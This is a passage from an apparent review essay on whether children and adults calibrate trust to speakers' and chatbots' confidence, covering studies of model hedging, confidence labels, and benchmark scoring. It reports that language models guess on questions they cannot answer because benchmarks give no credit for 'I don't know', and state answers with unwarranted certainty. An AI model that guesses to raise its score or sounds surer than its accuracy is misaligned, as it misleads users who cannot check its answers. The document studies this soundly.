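The result is very clear for adults but less clear for children. For 3-year-olds, the data barely distinguish a child who tracks a speaker's accuracy from one who judges each claim afresh. Data from a 2016 experiment by Bridgers and others, in which 4-year-olds heard one speaker, only just reach the threshold for preferring a model without self-knowledge to the full model.

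Gelpí and colleagues hoped that 4-year-olds would do better with two speakers to compare. Both speakers recommended the same failing block, but one said she was sure and the other said she was guessing. They then disagreed about new blocks, and this time both said they were sure. Adults favoured the former guesser by odds of 2.35 to 1, while the 49 children showed no clear preference, splitting 55% to 45%. With so few children, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 68%, so the experiment could easily have missed a preference as large as the one for justified confidence in the box experiments. The versions of the model also made similar predictions here, so the simplest version may have ranked first mostly because of its simplicity.

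### Why the studies disagree about age

In most of the studies that report success at four or five, children can succeed without comparing confidence with accuracy. They can rate the woman who bluffed about the boxes lower just by understanding that people who haven't looked don't know, and reject the woman who was wrong about whales just by remembering her mistake. The window story and the music machine are stricter tests because the two speakers (or two versions of the same speaker) make the same mistakes and differ only in calibration. Three- to six-year-olds haven't clearly passed these tests. Much of the disagreement about age is therefore about what counts as passing.

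The results for 5- and 6-year-olds conflict. They stuck with the overconfident witness in the window story, but stopped preferring the overconfident woman and became indifferent between the two women when neither had looked in the boxes. In both cases, the two speakers had equally good records. Birch and colleagues point to two differences that might explain this. Children in their box study saw four demonstrations instead of one, and they could tell at once that the confident woman had no grounds for her confidence. In the window story, children had to learn the colour of the ball and then revise what they thought of each witness. This explanation is plausible because adults fail under mental load, but it remains a guess because none of these experiments varied the number of demonstrations or the timing on its own.

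The ages for older children vary too. Gelpí and colleagues cite research in which children from about seven thought that intellectually humble people were nicer, more knowledgeable and better to learn from. This seems to conflict with the findings that 7- and 8-year-olds gave no credit for justified hesitation about the boxes, and that children under nine preferred an exact count of the world's leaves. The kind of question probably explains part of the difference. A child can see for herself why someone would hesitate over a hungry seal and one piece of shrimp, but hesitation over an ordinary fact looks like ignorance unless she knows what the speaker had to go on. For a child, questions about medicine are mostly like those ordinary facts, so her tolerance for hesitation over dilemmas may not help her much with them.

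All of these tasks are also easier than judging a real speaker. Each woman in the videos was either always or never calibrated, and the test came right after the demonstration. A real speaker might be overconfident a quarter of the time, and days might pass between answers that the child can check.

### A hedge or "I don't know"?

A hedged answer can still be wrong. Adults lose less trust in a speaker who hedged a wrong answer, but the 4-year-olds at the music machine lost about as much trust after a wrong guess as after a wrong claim to know. Someone who says "I don't know" has made no mistake, and 4-year-olds kept learning from her. So a speaker who wants a preschooler to believe her later probably does better to admit ignorance than to offer a guess that is likely to be wrong.

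A young child may also learn little from a good guess if it is hedged. Kushnir and colleagues report that a 4-year-old can learn a new word from a single confident statement. If the adult says "hmm, I'm not sure, I think this is called a…", recordings of brain activity suggest that the child remembers the event but doesn't learn the word. This may not hold for questions where the child wants a particular answer. The girl with the cough hopes to hear that she can have more syrup, so she may find a hedged answer harder to let go than a made-up word.

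Admitting ignorance can work less well when a child also hears a confident answer. The 4-year-olds who kept trusting the ignorant adult had no confident speaker to compare her with. The children asked about the leaves did, and those under nine tended to think the person who gave the absurd number was the better expert. A parent who says "I don't know, nobody does" may keep her child's trust in general, but on that question the child may still believe a brother, a video or a chatbot that gives a number.

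Young children handle uncertainty about the world better than uncertainty in the speaker. Kushnir and colleagues describe a study in which 5-year-olds watched objects set off a music machine. Black objects always worked, yellow ones never did, red ones worked 66% of the time and white ones 33%. Some children heard that "Red ones make it go and white ones do not", and later had trouble telling the unreliable objects from the reliable ones. Others heard that maybe the red ones *sometimes* made it go and the white ones sometimes didn't, and these children could tell the objects apart. It helped a great deal that the children could watch the machine for themselves. Still, a 5-year-old may get more from "this medicine sometimes makes children sick" than from "I'm not sure this medicine is safe", because "sometimes" describes the medicine and doesn't require her to judge how well the speaker can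 assess her own knowledge.

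## Do AI systems hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

The cousin who said "maybe in the shed, I'm guessing" deserved more trust the next day because she had hedged an answer that turned out to be wrong. A chatbot can earn trust in the same way only if it hedges more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some models did this fairly well when researchers told them to hedge. Many others hedged nearly as often on right answers as on wrong ones.

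### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence in seven languages. Internal confidence is how strongly a model favours an answer, regardless of how the reply is worded. Stated confidence is what the reply expresses, as a hedge or a number. Perceived confidence is how sure a reader takes the model to be.

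Researchers can estimate a language model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives B a probability of 0.42 and the other three letters a combined 0.28, its confidence in B is 0.42/0.70, or 0.60.

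Companies often hide these probabilities, so researchers also ask the same question repeatedly. If the model answers B in seven of ten replies, its confidence in B is 0.7. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) used a second model to check each sentence against freshly sampled replies. If two of ten new replies contradict a sentence, the first model's confidence in that sentence is 0.8.

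To measure perceived confidence, Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest chance the AI seemed to give its answer of being right. For about 11% of the phrases, including "I guess d", the speakers' ranges fell into groups that didn't overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more confident than most other speakers did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident.

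Researchers test whether a model's wording follows its internal confidence by scoring how decisive a sentence sounds to people, from 0 to 1, and comparing that score with the model's confidence. If "It's probably B" scores 0.68 and the model's internal confidence in B is 0.90, the gap is 0.22. A small average gap can mislead, because a model that is nearly always confident and always sounds certain will have a small gap even though its wording never changes. Averaging the gap separately at each level of confidence avoids this problem.

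Because a model can be internally confident of a wrong answer, researchers also compare confidence with accuracy. For discrimination they use the score introduced earlier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For calibration they group answers by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |share right − average confidence|)

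In the invented example of 100 answers, 30 were hedged and 70 were stated plainly. Half of the hedged answers and 90% of the plain ones were correct. If readers take a hedge to mean a 55% chance of being correct and a plain statement to mean a 98% chance, the calibration error is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.08, or about 0.07.

### How well hedges separate right answers from wrong ones

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) found that models' hedges didn't match their internal confidence, whatever their instructions. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, were more optimistic about instructions. They gave models SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, and converted the models' hedges into numbers using people's ratings of similar phrases. "I don't know" counted as zero confidence. The table shows discrimination scores for some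 of the models.

| Model | Hedges when only asked the question | Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | Numerical confidence on request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Most people just ask their question, so the first column is closest to what they would get from the bare model. A developer can add an instruction to hedge that users never see, which improved Claude Sonnet 4's hedging a great deal and GPT-5's hardly at all. GPT-5's confidence numbers did differ between right and wrong answers, so the model had some useful information about its own errors that it didn't express in words. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged well, but its confidence numbers were useless.

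Training can help too. Tao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on answers whose hedges matched its internal confidence. When the model was given only the question, its discrimination score rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer before answering also improved its hedges.

In November 2026, Terranova and colleagues reported less encouraging results from testing 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, then hedges, with stated percentages last. The models tended to state multiples of five and sometimes gave a confidence below 25%, even though the most likely of four options must have at least a 25% chance of being right. Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where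 the difference was not statistically significant.

On questions without answer options, which are more like what people ask chatbots, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. In free text, a token can be probable just because it makes the sentence fluent. But the hedges' discrimination score was only 0.56. A chatbot would score about that if it hedged 56% of its wrong answers and 43% of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If 22% of its answers were wrong, as in the invented example, a hedge would raise the chance of error only to 27%, which would lead hardly anyone to check the cough syrup label. The models tested were small and medium-sized open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems may do better.

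### Does each hedge have a stable meaning for the model?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, in which case users could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

The average internal confidence behind each hedge was fairly stable within one kind of task but less stable across tasks. Someone who learned what GPT-5's hedges meant from one set of questions would misjudge its internal confidence by an average of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different set. Different hedges also had similar meanings. On a typical set of questions, the standard deviation of the averages for different hedges was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models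 used hedges more consistently across tasks but distinguished less between one hedge and another.

For many models, the most dependable information is whether there is a hedge at all. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order on different tasks when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a few models changed little.

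Many five-year-olds can't tell "I think" from "I guess", but with these models they wouldn't lose much by treating the two alike. Designs that use a finely graded scale of hedges can mislead readers who learn the scale, because they will see distinctions that the model doesn't reliably make.

### Certainty as the default

It is easier to judge whether a model should be uncertain when logic determines the right amount of doubt. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used 450 short stories with questions of this kind. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue box? The only sound answer is that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the pencil is certainly in the blue one.

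In one test, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered questions about stories and expressed uncertainty in one of three ways: in words, by answering "I don't know", or with a score from 1 to 5. When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases with words, 27% with "I don't know" and 80% with scores. Any score below 5 counted as uncertain.

The researchers then looked for patterns of activity inside the model that pushed it towards words such as "is" or "might". They found a small group of features that produced uncertainty. When they suppressed the 20 most important, the model stopped expressing uncertainty altogether, even on stories where it had done so correctly. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. This model therefore seems to express certainty by default.

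Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 answers that were worded too confidently, and tripling their strength changed 30 of 82 unjustified answers to "I don't know". The same tripling corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical scores, so the scores did not simply restate the doubt expressed in words. This is another reason to base a printed percentage on the system's track record rather than ask a model like this one for it.

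If larger models work similarly, a plain statement is hard to interpret, because the model may have good grounds for its answer or the override may have failed. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested only one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, and they cite evidence that both size and reasoning reduce overconfidence.

### Why training rewards a guess

Models are first trained to predict text, which makes some errors likely even if the text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors are especially likely for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. It could still learn to say "I don't know" in later training, and the question is why that training doesn't teach it to.

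Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare and improve models. Most of them work like a school exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know": 0

If a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where a blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would gain about 3 points on average and make about 997 mistakes, while a model that admitted it didn't know would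 score zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could still rate it below an answer containing false statements.

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If it should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes the expected score of a guess

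*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows what a guess is worth at different penalties, compared with zero for "I don't know".

| Chance the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
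| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The second column might suit a pub quiz, and the last column, or something stricter, might suit a child's question about medicine. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that matching penalties to real harms would be impractical, since the harm depends on the user and the use. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the instructions state them.

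The argument explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges. A grader who looks only at the final answer gives "I'm not sure, but it's probably 1987" full marks if 1987 is right, so hedging would neither raise nor lower a model's score. Other pressures must therefore affect the tone. One comes from reward models, which developers use to score answers during later training, largely on the basis of human preferences. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models tend to favour confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. If the people who rate answers trust confident speakers as readily as other listeners do, their ratings will train models to sound sure.

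### How often leading models guess

OpenAI's account compares two of its own models on SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini's answers are much more reliable for a listener than o4-mini's, although o4-mini ranks higher when only right answers are counted. When GPT-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time (22 out of 48), compared with 24% for o4-mini. With a penalty of one point per error, the scores per 100 questions would be −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini.

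Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, publishes a similar measure for newer systems. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and reports how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. By this measure, GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 33% (26 out of 78) and o4-mini's would be 99%.

Artificial Analysis uses its own questions, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November the rate had risen to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). That model was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, but it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between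 Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and in October Artificial Analysis put it at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from about September. OpenAI explains how this can happen using a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can easily decline to answer, whereas one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough.

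The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right, which affects how many errors reach the user. A model that answers 60 of 100 hard questions correctly and has a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers. One that answers only 40 correctly but has a rate of 4% would give about 2. The first model is more useful to someone who can check its answers, but the second is safer for a user who has no way to check.

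These figures compare guessing with declining to answer and don't measure hedging. The first model's rate would be 59% whether it hedged all 24 of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, or stated every answer plainly. In the first case, an adult who understood the hedges could avoid every mistake.

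## Do hedges and confidence labels from AI calibrate adult users?

Even a well-placed hedge can prevent a mistake only if the user responds to it. To find out whether hedges help users tell right answers from wrong ones or just lower trust, researchers have to measure how often users accept each kind of answer. Users have become better at telling them apart if acceptance of wrong answers falls much more than acceptance of right ones, but if both fall equally, users have only become warier.

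### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI. A second group saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Two more groups saw the same answers, but half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

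The engine was right on four of the eight questions. The table gives estimates from a statistical model, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the overall accuracy.

| Group | Agreed with the engine | Right overall | Right when the engine was right | Right when the engine was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
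| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced users' agreement with the engine by six percentage points and raised their accuracy by nine. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy can't have come from calibration, because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge. A hedge was as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one, so it gave no information about whether the answer was right.

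Accuracy rose anyway because people did better without the engine. It was right half the time, while people without it were right about 74% of the time, nearly always after searching the web. Almost anything that made people rely on the engine less was therefore likely to help them. Those who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones, so the hedges prompted some of them to check.

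A reminder like this may do harm when the system is more accurate. Within the first-person group, people got 92.9% of questions right when the engine gave a plain right answer and 89.2% when it hedged a right answer. When the engine was wrong, they got 43.6% right without a hedge and 52.0% with one. So a hedge cost 3.7 points on right answers and gained 8.4 points on wrong ones. If the engine's error rate is *e*, a randomly placed hedge breaks even when

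8.4 × *e* = 3.7 × (1 − *e*)

which gives an error rate of about 31%. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 43%. The figures behind these estimates come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. Still, they suggest that random hedges could lower accuracy if a chatbot were wrong only one time in ten.

First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When the engine gave an unhedged wrong answer, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal group got 32.8% right, so impersonal hedges apparently didn't have the same effect.

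Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect overall than first-person ones, but they separated hedged answers from plain ones more sharply. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% for people who saw first-person hedges. A designer whose hedges were well placed would want this selectivity, but a single experiment with about 90 people in each group isn't enough to establish it.

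People also interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limits, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system than the group that saw only plain answers, with average ratings of 2.91 and 3.25 out of 5. Most of the 186 people who saw hedges took them to mean that the system had trouble answering the question. A few thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system seem more human, and people who read hedges that way have little reason to check anything.

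### Better judgements without better answers

Steyvers and colleagues studied the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence. In their first experiments, American adults read a model's usual explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

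The models' internal confidence had discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this shortfall the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates matched the models' actual accuracy less closely than the models' internal confidence did. On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

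The next experiments changed the wording, so that explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates followed the wording for every model, but the wording was at first unrelated to the model's confidence. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers could select the estimates for which wording and confidence matched, such as those made after "I am not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low. Both gaps were smaller among these estimates.

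This is much better evidence of calibration than the medical experiment, because it shows that adults can use hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones when hedged answers are more often wrong. But it is a simulation in which nobody used a system that hedged well throughout, so it doesn't show whether people would learn to rely on such hedges.

Uncertainty phrasing can help people gauge accuracy, according to the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2025), but this didn't lead to better decisions. Participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

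These experiments show that the effect of a hedge depends heavily on what the listener can do about a doubtful answer. Even uninformative hedges improved people's answers in the medical experiment, because people could look things up, while informative hedges didn't help in the exam experiments, where people had only their own knowledge to fall back on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier study by Zhang and others. Confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

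Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short explanations (medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5) and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident after long explanations and least confident after bare statements. Their discrimination scores were about the same, at 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

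Adults evidently judge a chatbot partly by how much it writes, as children did with the puppet that gave more detail. So a chatbot weakens its hedge when it writes "I'm not sure" and then explains its answer at length.

### When a hedge lands on a right answer

A real system can't hedge only its errors, because it can't detect exactly which answers are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested how much this matters, using recordings of puzzles that people had solved with the AI model GPT-4.1. The person could see the finished pattern and described each piece needed. The model chose from 24 pieces, and the person couldn't see its choice.

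In the experiment, 210 British adults read these exchanges from the person's point of view. After the model placed a piece, they said whether they would accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The model chose the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted | Difference |
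| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% | 1 point |
| A precise description of the piece added | 57% | 79% | 21 points |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 36% | 74% | 37 points |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong placements as readily as right ones. Messages that described the chosen piece helped even without a hedge, because people could compare the description with the instruction.

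In the third version, the researchers used the correct solutions to hedge about half of the errors and nothing else. People accepted 34% of the hedged errors, compared with 59% of the same errors when they had only the description. Their acceptance of correct placements hardly changed, so they were better at telling correct placements from errors. They did about as well as people who could see the board.

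The fourth version is closer to what a real system could do. It hedged whenever the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold, which happened on about half of the placements. The hedge carried almost no information, since 69% of hedged placements were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance. Acceptance of correct hedged placements fell from 87% to 49%. The researchers didn't test that second drop separately, but it is large.

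These people had good evidence that the placements were right. Without a hedge, 87% accepted them, presumably because the description matched the instruction. The hedge made many people reject their own correct judgement. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that carried no hedge, 62% instead of 56%. That rise may be chance, but it is consistent with people taking the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

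Even a reasonably informative hedge could do harm if people reacted to it like this. The invented chatbot in the first example hedged 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If acceptance fell by 38 percentage points on the right answers and 16 on the wrong ones, users would reject about six more right answers to avoid about two wrong ones. This is only a rough guide, because the puzzle task is very different from asking for advice.

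### What does "85% confident" mean to people?

Chatbots could also print a confidence label or percentage below an answer. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of such labels. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. The first column of the table lists some of the interpretations that came up, applied to the label "85% confident", and the second gives a conclusion someone might reasonably draw from each.

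| Reading | Possible conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| There is an 85% chance that the answer is right | It could be wrong, so check if it matters |
| 85% of the answer is right | Most of it is safe to use, but some detail is wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites | The rest came from somewhere else |
| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to check again |

These readings call for different actions. A 23-year-old said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked, so "I wouldn't need to do that." A 17-year-old thought a percentage showed how faithfully the answer followed its source, which doesn't indicate whether the source is right. Several people switched readings during the same interview.

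Most of the eight preferred percentages to words such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact, although some objected that a percentage didn't show how it was calculated. The 17-year-old said that if his own health were at stake, he would want the figure to be 100%, which an honest chatbot could seldom give him.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

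They then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI regularly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

Some participants saw no confidence indicator or only sources. The rest saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which was a small label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

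| Answers | Average accuracy rating |
| --- | --- |
| Marked high confidence | 3.77 |
| Marked low confidence | 3.62 |
| Actually right | 3.77 |
| Actually wrong | 3.62 |

The indicators changed people's ratings in the right direction, but only by 0.15 points. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so people could barely tell them apart. The indicators' effect was similar for right and wrong answers, and it didn't clearly depend on whether they used percentages or words.

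Even perfectly accurate indicators would have left these people far from able to identify the wrong answers. If every right answer carried a high-confidence indicator and every wrong one a low-confidence indicator, the two effects would add up to about 0.31 points. That is about a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 0.91. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the discrimination score would be about 0.59, compared with 0.55 if people had no useful indicator.

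The experiment may understate the effect confidence indicators can have in real use. Each person judged a single screenshot, had no decision to make and lost nothing by being wrong. Participants also had no chance to learn over time how reliable an "85%" from this chatbot was. The indicators' effect on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics, although Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators worked less well for medical answers.

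### After a confident mistake

Participants then learned whether the chatbot had been right and rated their trust in it again. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Trust fell most after wrong answers marked high confidence. This fits the earlier experiments in which adults lost less trust in a speaker who had only guessed.

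The level of confidence shown had only a small effect, however. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. This gap of about 0.15 points is less than a tenth of the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. It may also be partly because people who saw high confidence began with more trust and so had more to lose. The 17-year-old in the interviews expected to react much more strongly, saying that he would be "very mad" about a confident error and would probably stop using AI.

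According to Poelitz and colleagues, earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin similarly found that a system's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

Hedging might help a company protect its chatbot's reputation after a mistake, but continuing to trust the chatbot helps users only if it deserves that trust. The effect also depends on someone revealing the mistake, as the researchers did here on the next screen.

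### More detailed hedges and moderate ones

The 17-year-old also suggested marking the doubtful parts of an answer so that users would know what to check. The evidence on this idea is discouraging so far, although the idea sounds better than a single hedge for the whole answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's answer: on individual words, on the relations between things mentioned, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. With marks on relations, people agreed no more often, but they clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and reported relying on the AI more. Marks on relations or on the whole answer, but not on words, made people less confident in their own final answers.

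A vague hedge led some people in the medical experiment to search the web, while more detailed marks led people to search less. This may be because "I'm not sure" gives readers only a reason to look elsewhere, while a carefully marked answer can look as if somebody has already checked it. The 23-year-old interpreted high confidence that way.

Other kinds of highlighting have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. They also cite work by Do and others in which colouring phrases by their factual accuracy made answers easier to check and increased people's trust in them.

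The strength of a hedge matters as well as its detail. *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) compared high, medium and low levels of expressed uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results on every measure in the study, whether or not the AI was accurate. This resembles people's preference for human advisers who give a probability but don't say they are unsure.

It is a problem for calibrated trust if people respond best to moderate hedging "whether or not the AI was accurate." A company that wanted to be trusted would then hedge every answer moderately, and its hedges would not help users spot the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but they put improving accuracy first, especially for hard tasks and weak systems.

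### The same hedge in another language

People rely on AI replies with the same kind of hedge to different degrees in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, along with the beginning of an AI reply, such as "I think it's…". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

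People relied on confidently worded answers most of the time in every language: 66% in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on explicitly confident ones. For both adults and children, leaving out the hedge seems to be enough to make an answer sound sure.

The Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, and GPT-4o also produced more of them in Japanese than in English. The extra hedges didn't protect users, who discounted them. Discounting hedges is sensible if people hedge about equally often whether or not they know something, but it is a poor response to a chatbot that hedges only when it has reason to.

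Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often confidently worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this gives

English: 0.66 × 0.11 ≈ 7%

Japanese: 0.79 × 0.15 ≈ 12%

The percentages are only rough because the calculation uses trivia questions for the people and exam questions for the model. The study also used written replies that stopped before the answer, so people had little besides the wording to judge by.

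Designers can't assume that a translated "I'm not sure, but" will work as well as the original. Families that often hedge out of politeness may discount a chatbot's hedges as politeness too, though these studies didn't test that.

### What users question in real conversations

Researchers ask people in experiments to pay attention to an answer, but people may not do so at home. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 real chatbot replies, each paired with the user's next message, and used a language model to sort the messages. They distinguished checking ("Are you sure?") from challenging (saying the answer was wrong or offering a different one). When a reply contained a claim that could be checked and the user responded to it, the user checked or challenged it 29% of the time.

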